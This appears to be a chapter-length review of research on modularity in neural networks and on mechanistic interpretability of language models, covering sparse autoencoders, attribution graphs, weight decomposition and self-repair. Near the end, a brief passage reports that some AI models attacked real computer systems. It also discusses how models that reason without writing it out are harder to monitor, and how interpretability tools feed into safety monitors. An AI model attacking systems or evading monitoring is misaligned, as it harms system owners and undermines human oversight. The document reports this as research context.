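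The method also failed on pairs of tasks that share a computation. For the comparison task and a version with a delay between the two stimuli, the index reached only 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network, even with the most favourable settings. This is reassuring, but the index would be close to zero even if comparison and memory were perfectly separate parts, as Driscoll and colleagues' motifs might be. The delayed task needs everything the simpler task needs, plus memory, so damage to the comparison would impair both tasks and nothing could impair the simpler task alone.

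### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in networks that label pictures and in language models. For pictures, they redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings and trained a map to bring pictures with the same content together in one subspace and pictures with the same style together in another. They then took new pictures and listed each one's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace.

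Sorting the units of Swin-Base, an image network, barely separated style from content. Pictures in the same style were only 1.1 times as common among the neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace. This ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear map. The equivalent ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other image networks showed the same pattern, but the ResNets, a widely used family, hardly separated style from content.

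For language, they compared pairs of sentences with the same meaning and pairs with the same grammatical structure but different words. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, sorting units again failed to separate meaning from grammar. With a general linear map, searching the meaning subspace found a sentence's grammatical match only about 5 per cent as often as searching the grammar subspace did. Shared words may explain some of the success in matching meanings, since a paraphrase often repeats words from the original.

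This evidence is weaker than the evidence from recurrent networks because it shows only that the information can be separated. The researchers didn't test whether removing the content subspace would stop the network from recognising objects but leave it able to judge textures, though they name this test as a natural next step. They removed parts only from the recurrent networks, although their abstract describes the whole method as causal.

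Their motion and colour experiment shows why directions need to be tested by removing them. An older method found one direction that best predicted how strongly the dots were moving and another that best predicted their colour. These directions accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in each signal, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Information about style or grammar could likewise be easy to find in a direction that the network barely uses.

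Another concern is that some of the maps for pictures stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, so they may have relied on differences too small to affect the network's later layers. Saha and colleagues found good separation over a wide range of stretching, and none when the labels were shuffled. Removing the subspaces would still be a better test.

### Modules in wiring and in activity

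Searching for directions ignores the wiring, which a designer can control. Béna and Goodman found that paired digit-reading modules specialised only weakly unless very few connections joined them. They also tested what else would make the modules specialise.

When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of connections between the modules. When both modules received both digits, it depended most on their size, and they specialised once each was too small to recognise two digits. Larger modules could recognise both without specialising. This fits Driscoll and colleagues' finding that larger networks go on sharing motifs, since extra units don't by themselves lead a network to separate its functions.

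Specialisation also depended on the inputs. If the two digits were usually the same, the modules didn't specialise, because recognising one digit was usually enough to identify the other. In some designs, one module took over the final decision while the other supplied information. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a division of labour, but their measures counted it as a lack of specialisation because they covered only specialisation in one digit.

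Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, defined modules by activity instead of wiring, grouping units that tend to rise and fall together. Their network had to decide which of two noisy signals was stronger on average. Two of the four modules they found tracked the difference between the signals, one becoming more active when the first signal was stronger and the other when the second was. When they cut the first module's connections to the output, accuracy fell to nearly zero on trials where the first signal was stronger and stayed high on the others. Cutting the second module's connections had the opposite effect.

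This apparently perfect double dissociation has a simpler explanation. The network chooses whichever of two output units is more active. If cutting the first module's connections makes it always choose the second signal, it will be wrong on every trial of one kind and right on every trial of the other. The two modules would then do a single job together, like the two pans of a balance. A method that looks for directions might find just one part, since both modules track the same difference.

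Tanner and colleagues also trained one network on two tasks and could tell which task it was performing just from how its units were grouped. The modules changed with the task, so a map made during one task may be wrong during another.

### A formal test for classifiers

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition for networks that sort inputs into classes. They make one component for each class by copying the network and switching off half of the copy's units, without changing its weights. A program learns which units to switch off. The answer is the class that gets the highest score from its own component.

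A smaller network can match the original on most inputs and still differ where the original's decision is close. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the two on the fifth of inputs for which the original's best and second-best scores are closest. In their experiments, a network counts as decomposable if it meets three conditions:

- The combined components disagree with the original on at most 10 per cent of these close cases.
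- No two components overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that at least one of them uses.
- Each component leaves out at least 30 per cent of the units.

They tested BERT-small, a small language network, on two sets of texts:

| Task | What the method removes | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 classes | Whole units, chosen for each class | 5.2% | 0.36 | Pass |
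| Encyclopedia entries, 14 classes | Single weights, by a standard method | 1.0% | 0.99 | Fail |
| News stories (AG News), 4 classes | Whole units, chosen for each class | 21% | 0.40 | Fail |

The second row shows why the definition needs a limit on overlap. The components in that row reproduce the original's decisions almost perfectly, but only because they are all nearly the same network.

Two image networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, could not be divided successfully when tested on photographs of ten kinds of object. Removing whole units produced components that were different enough but made too many errors. Removing individual weights could preserve the networks' decisions only if the components were almost identical. Lee and colleagues conclude that language networks largely keep their decisions when divided, but that image networks often cannot be divided without changing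 their decisions.

The contrast between language and vision rests on very little evidence, because the language network passed the test on only one of its two tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that with just four classes, each component has to cover a wider range of news, but they note that the two sets of texts also differ in subject and vocabulary.

The limit on overlap is also easy to meet. Two components that each kept a random half of the units would share a quarter of all units and use three-quarters between them, giving an overlap of a third. The largest overlap in the successful case was 0.36, about what random halves would give. The network may have parts specialised for each class, or it may be so redundant that many different halves of it would work.

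The components are also less reliable separately than together. In the successful case, the worst component disagreed with the original on 51 per cent of close cases, but the other components' scores compensated. A researcher who studied that component alone would learn little about how the whole network decides.

### A search for modules in large language models

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided all the units they recorded in three language models into groups. The largest model had 7 billion weights. Their program sorts units and texts into matching groups at the same time, looking for the arrangement that makes each group of units most active on its own texts while avoiding very small groups.

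Another language model then helped to name the groups, with names such as "Algorithmic Programming" and "Writing", by summarising the texts that activated them most. When Yu and colleagues asked for 20 groups instead of 10, the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing. With 15 groups in the largest model, the average activity of each group predicted a text's category with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for a standard clustering method.

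These groups are useful summaries of which units are active together, but they are weak evidence for functional modules. The program puts every unit in exactly one group and produces as many groups as the researchers request, so it would also divide a network that had no modules. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a unit may take part in other functions and treat its group as indicating its main function. They do not report testing whether silencing the programming group would stop a model from programming while leaving its writing intact.

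### Why the tests disagree

The original six-unit animal shows how much the result depends on the definition. The definitions in the table disagree about its middle units, M1 and M2, which carry light plus odour and light minus odour:

| Definition of a part | Parts in the middle stage |
|---|---|
| Units densely connected to each other (Béna and Goodman) | None, since M1 and M2 don't connect |
| Directions that an experimenter can remove separately (Saha and colleagues) | Two, after a 45-degree rotation |
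| Units that rise and fall together (Tanner and colleagues) | One if light varies more than odour, two if odour varies more |
| Different sets of units, each enough for one output (Lee and colleagues) | None, since steering and speed both need both units |
| Units most active on the same inputs (Yu and colleagues) | Two, if the researcher asks for two |

The third row follows from simple arithmetic. A change in light moves M1 and M2 in the same direction and a change in odour moves them in opposite directions, so whether they seem to belong together depends on which signal varies more. The same animal would have one module in a place where light varies more and two in a place where odour does, with no change in its wiring.

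The same reason explains some apparent conflicts between the experiments. Saha and colleagues separated content from style in vision transformers, whereas Lee and colleagues failed when they tried to separate classes of object in the same type of network by choosing units. Saha and colleagues also failed when they could only sort units.

The most useful definition depends on what the researcher wants to do. Running only part of a network to save computing power requires a set of units that works without the rest. To disable one ability, a researcher can instead use a direction that involves all the units, provided an experiment has shown that removing it leaves other abilities intact. Saha and colleagues note that in a brain, separate units also reduce wiring and make local damage more likely to spare other functions. These advantages mostly disappear in an artificial network because its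 units have no physical location.

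## How language models are explained by their parts

To explain why a language model wrote a particular word, researchers have to show that the model's parts can be separated, then describe what each part does and how the parts combine. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. Its methods and difficulties resemble those of neuroscience, but language models are much easier to experiment on than brains.

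### How far the comparison with brains holds

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these lists and adds to them, using two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a head's attention pattern sets how much it copies from each token. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) consist of ordinary units and process each token's list separately.

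A transformer is feed-forward within a single step because signals pass through its layers once to produce each new token. The model then adds the token to the text and starts again, which creates a feedback loop outside the network, like the one between a fly's swallowing muscles and the sensors in its pharynx. This loop lets a model that writes out its reasoning build on what it has written. However, the results of a late layer can get back to an early layer only through the chosen token, which carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 16 bits, if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Researchers can read and alter everything that passes through this loop, which nobody can do with the feedback in a monkey's visual cortex.

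Some newer models also loop internally. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion weights that sends its activity through the same block of layers many times before it produces a token. Unrolling the loop makes the model feed-forward again, but the intermediate results no longer appear as text.

Gradient descent, unlike natural selection, doesn't depend on chance mutations. Standard training also doesn't penalize long connections, and the populations that Clune and colleagues evolved without such a penalty rarely became modular. But like evolution, each training step makes a small change to a network that already works to some extent, so parts that form later can come to depend on those that formed earlier.

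The biggest difference is that researchers can record every unit in a language model, change any weight, run the same input again on an identical copy, and save copies throughout training. The model's weights and code also include almost everything that affects its behaviour, whereas the circuit diagram of Thompson's chip left out some physical detail that the chip relied on. The hard part is finding a description of the model short enough for a person to reason with.

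### Features from sparse autoencoders

Because a network can carry more features than it has units, many researchers look for directions in its activity instead of studying single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to find such directions. It rewrites a list of activities x as a sum of directions d, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

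Training reduces the mismatch between the two sides and penalises the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given text, so a person can look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name what they have in common.

In the earlier example of superposition, with three signals in two units, a sparse autoencoder could find all three directions. But if it reads them with weighted sums, light and odour will still come out at half strength when they occur together, and it will rebuild only half of the activity, leaving the rest as residual error.

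A well-known early feature in a small model with 512 units seemed to stand for "God". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how such labels came into doubt. On closer inspection, a "God" feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams that mapped the same model also found different features.

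Researchers measure how faithful the features are by replacing a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into a single layer of GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute.

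This measure is harsh because most of a model's training goes into the last small improvements in its predictions. But many of the model's rarer abilities may come from those improvements, so a list of features that misses them leaves out a lot. A list of features also can't show which features the model uses, or what it uses them for.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a way to follow features from a prompt to the model's next word in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym.

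The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, first trained a cross-layer transcoder. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing the activity at one point. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the prompt they were studying, the researchers then added the error term needed to make each layer's output exactly right. They also froze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep the activity at a standard size, using the values from that prompt.

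These adjustments make the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. It is

A = a × w

where a is the activity of the earlier feature and w is the combined weight of all the direct routes from it to the later one. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Drawn as arrows, they form an attribution graph, which the researchers prune to the most influential features. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

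The graph for the acronym has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word excite features for saying its first letter in the right position, and these excite features for saying "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym that already starts with N.

Without the adjustments, the transcoder is a poor substitute for the MLPs. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder led to the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, and the original was right on them but less than 80 per cent confident. With the adjustments, the match is perfect by construction, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that it holds only for the given input, because the errors differ between prompts. A perfect match also doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same. Ameisen and colleagues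 therefore strengthened or weakened features in the original model and checked whether the effects fitted the graph, which they mostly did.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on unexplained errors. The completeness score is the share of the features' inputs that comes from other features or from the prompt. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small models. Errors that accumulate along a route could produce this gap. For example, if 95 per cent of the input is explained at each of four steps, 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of the influence is free of errors at the end.

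*Circuit-Diff* (2026) tests how these scores change when a model is edited. Its researchers edited the weights so that a model gave a new answer to one factual question, then applied the old transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06. On prompts about other facts, neither changed much. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not restore the replacement score. An attribution graph may therefore be a poor guide to a model's behavior after someone changes the part it describes, though it is encouraging that the effect was mostly limited to the edited fact.

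### Why the model looked where it did

Freezing the attention patterns leaves out another part of the explanation. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which their method takes as given.

The omission is worse for other prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original attribution graph showed only that the model said "B" because it had attended to the "B" in the question. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say that this kind of gap makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts.

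Researchers have partly explained where attention heads attend by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. On a multiple-choice question, the heads that chose the answer attended to features for "correct answer" on the tokens of option B. Weakening these features there and adding them to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

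The method explains why an attention head gives one token a high score, but how much the head attends to that token also depends on the other tokens' scores, and the method doesn't automatically show why those were lower. According to the reference site Knowledge Atlas, the original graphs give satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts.

### Dividing the weights

Features describe a model's activity, whereas the weights determine what the model does with it. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore split up the weights themselves. The six-unit animal shows how this works. Its first set of weights sends light and odour to M1 and M2, and can be written as a sum of two pieces:

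| Connection | All weights | Light piece | Odour piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light to M1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Light to M2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Odour to M1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odour to M2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The method is meant to split the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few pieces as possible needed on any given input. Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activity and writes to one direction in the outgoing activity. When there is light but no odour, for example, an experimenter can delete the odour piece without changing anything.

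A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token. To pass the test, the model's output must stay the same when the experimenter removes any combination of the pieces estimated to be unneeded. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing either alone changes the output, but removing both has no effect, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly count both as unneeded. Single lesions of the guide, the rival and the brake are misleading for the same reason. Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues test random combinations and also search for the most damaging ones.

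In a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, the method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in place. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 2.71 is equivalent to choosing at random among 15 tokens, and a loss of 3.02 to choosing among about 20.

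| Pieces kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| All pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

These figures compare well with the 10 per cent for GPT-4, where the autoencoder replaced only one layer, but the comparison is rough because the two models are so different. The unneeded pieces must still contribute something together, because the model does better with random fractions of them than with none (third and fourth rows).

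The results of searching for damaging combinations are more worrying. After 20 steps of searching, the model's predictions had diverged moderately from the original (0.83, where 0 means identical). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition isn't robust to a search that long, but they argue that complete robustness may not be desirable.

A better result is that the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when the method had up to eight times as much room. This is some evidence that the parts belong to the model and not to the method. Transcoders, by contrast, produced more features when given more room, mostly by splitting broad ones into narrow ones. Yu and colleagues likewise found as many groups in language models as they asked for.

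The pieces also span multiple attention heads. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers usually treat that head as a part with that function. In this model, a single pair of pieces made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between the two pieces eliminated this tendency in all of those heads. Someone who ablated one head at a time would have studied only part of this shared mechanism each time.

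The method has so far been tried on small models, and some pieces seemed to serve two unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues edited pieces by hand and changed how their model predicts emotions. This is a direct test of understanding, but they call it a proof of concept.

### When the rest of the model compensates

Ablation can mislead in language models because, as after brain damage, the remaining parts may compensate for what was removed. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer from a model while it completed factual statements, and found that a later layer often partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, so the models had not been trained to work with parts missing. The experiments also gave some support to analysing the model in parts, since removing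 one layer usually affected only a few later layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across models of different sizes and on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and erratic, and sometimes overshot, leaving the model more confident than before. Part of it came from rescaling. Before the final step, a transformer rescales each token's list of numbers to a standard length. Suppose two parts add contributions of 3 and 4 at right angles, for a total length of 5. Rescaled to a length of 1, the second contribution counts for 4/5, or 0.8. If the first part is removed, the total length is 4 and the second contribution counts for 1, a quarter more than before, although the second part did nothing different. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling could restore up to 30 per cent of a head's lost direct effect.

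Kamath and colleagues met what looks like the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to interfere with between 3 and 10 per cent of its attention heads to stop the model from completing "Aunt" with the "Sally" it had read earlier. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to interfere with fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads were taking over, but left closer study for future work.

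This compensation happens because later layers receive different input, so it doesn't need feedback connections or time to rewire. It therefore counts against the assumption that undamaged parts keep working as before, even in a feed-forward network. But researchers can measure how much of an effect comes from compensation by freezing the other parts, which neurologists can't do in a stroke patient.

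### Several explanations of one behaviour

Different circuits can produce the same stomach rhythm in different crabs. A single artificial network can also support several explanations at once. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several sub-networks could each reproduce the whole network's behaviour, and several algorithms could match its internal activity.

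The animal with two light cells is a simple case. Either cell can turn it fully, so explanations that use the first cell, the second, or both all reproduce its steering. Only the explanation with both cells correctly predicts the effect of removing one. Further experiments can therefore rule out some explanations, but others may make the same predictions for every experiment anyone devises. It is also unclear how far results from such tiny networks apply to large models, which have to reproduce far more behaviour with the same weights.

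A more basic error is to find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found "active" voxels because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that sparse autoencoders and other common methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. It recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do.

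That advice applies most to methods that rely on labels. Features in a random network can have plausible-looking labels, but such a network is unlikely to pass a test like the multiple-choice one, in which researchers changed the answer by moving the "correct answer" features.

### Training models to be easier to divide

If ordinary models are hard to separate into parts, researchers could train models that are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI kept nearly all of a model's weights at zero throughout training, so each unit had only a few connections. Then, for each of several simple tasks, they removed the parts of the model that the task didn't require.

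One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit that remained was small enough to describe in full. One unit detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. This circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed without it.

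Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Limiting the number of connections resembles the connection cost in Clune and colleagues' simulated evolution and had a similar effect, although here the limit was fixed in advance and gradient descent set the connections within it.

A sparse model needs between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits simple in models with more than a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model may also solve a task differently from the models people use. The researchers have begun linking sparse models to ordinary ones, so that a change to the first has a predictable effect on the second, but their results are preliminary.

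### Training history as evidence

Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) criticises researchers for studying only finished models. Europeans once explained the cuckoo's egg in another bird's nest as an honour for the host, because they looked for a purpose in nature as they found it. Saphra thinks interpretability researchers make the same mistake when they assume that any structure they find must be useful to the model.

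In networks that label photographs, many units respond mainly to one class of object. Researchers found that they could remove these units with little harm, even though their selectivity makes them look important. *The Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training* (Ranadive and colleagues, 2023) reports that such units appear in the first few rounds of training and then become less common. Discouraging them early damaged the final network, while discouraging them later had little effect. The ones in the finished network are mostly leftovers, much like the unused units in the Sussex group's robots.

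A temporary ability can also share parts with the one that replaces it. *Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning* (Singh et al., 2025) describes small transformers that, during training, first learned to answer by using examples in the prompt and later relied more on what their weights had stored. The two strategies competed, but the first could emerge quickly only because the second was slowly developing. Dividing the network into one part per strategy would have been wrong at every stage because the strategies shared some circuitry.

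He and colleagues call research that draws on a network's training developmental interpretability. Its large advantage over the study of animal evolution is that researchers can rerun training with one thing changed, as Ranadive and colleagues did. It is less useful to anyone without copies of the network saved during training, which companies seldom release for their most capable models. As with the evolved robots, studying a network's history can't replace testing the finished network.

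### Whether to keep taking models apart

Many researchers still hope to reverse engineer language models. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on it. The most optimistic recent argument for this work came from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who claimed in October 2026 that single neurons were never as muddled as people thought.

One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, long a standard case of one neuron representing unrelated concepts. He thinks it detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 per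 cent of a sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, is about 90 per cent, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

Better tools explain some of the increase, but *I Can See Everything* points out that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata's idea of a single meaning is too loose, and worries that understanding part of what a neuron does would not reveal what it does in combination with others. The second objection seems more serious, because someone who can accurately name what a neuron responds to may still know little about its effects, as Lange and colleagues found when they grouped units by responses and by effects. *Datasets Determine the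 Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) cites some evidence about effects from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. That suggests that a model uses few neurons at a time, but not that a person could follow how they interact.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue partly by analogy with brains and the weather, complex systems that scientists make progress on by studying patterns in the whole instead of tracing every neuron or molecule. They think researchers should treat language models the same way. They also doubt that anyone could compress a model that takes up terabytes into an explanation a person could grasp.

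The analogy to neuroscience is the weaker part of the argument. Neuroscientists study broad patterns partly because they can't record every neuron or repeat an experiment exactly, but researchers can do both with a language model. A large, complex system can still be nearly decomposable if its parts interact weakly enough.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence from models is stronger. Researchers at Google DeepMind had spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions, but their explanation worked only partly when they replaced the usual letters with random ones. Sparse autoencoders had also disappointed in practical use. Kamath and colleagues have since made more progress on multiple-choice questions, but they too studied particular prompts, and their explanation might also fail on a new format.

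Both large teams that once aimed to explain language models fully have changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted towards research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months.

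Lindsey's reasons come from work on models rather than biology. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partial answers are needed more urgently than before. Anthropic's models have sometimes misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including attacking real computer systems. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers can learn less than they used to from the loop through text, which is the easiest part of a model to monitor.

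Lindsey does use biology in a review on Neuronpedia, where he, Nanda and Tom McGrath compare language models to living organisms because the mechanisms of both emerged without anyone designing them. They offer the analogy as a guide to studying models, a more modest use than Hendrycks and Hiscott's. Saphra's use lies between the two, since she took a hypothesis from evolution that experiments on networks then supported.

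Part of the disagreement is about which kind of explanation to look for first. He et al. borrow three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrate them with a cash register. The highest level is what the register does, which is add prices. The middle level is the procedure it uses, such as adding digits and carrying. The lowest is the gears or electronics that carry out the procedure. He et al. thought interpretability research had concentrated on the lowest level and neglected the highest. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to work from the top down, starting with patterns in a model's overall activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

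Anthropic's newer tools also leave most of the mechanism unexplained. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that translates a model's internal activity directly into text that a person can read without first interpreting thousands of features. Lindsey says such tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company already uses, but are not yet reliable enough to be its main protection. Like any decoder's output, the text may describe information that the model never uses.
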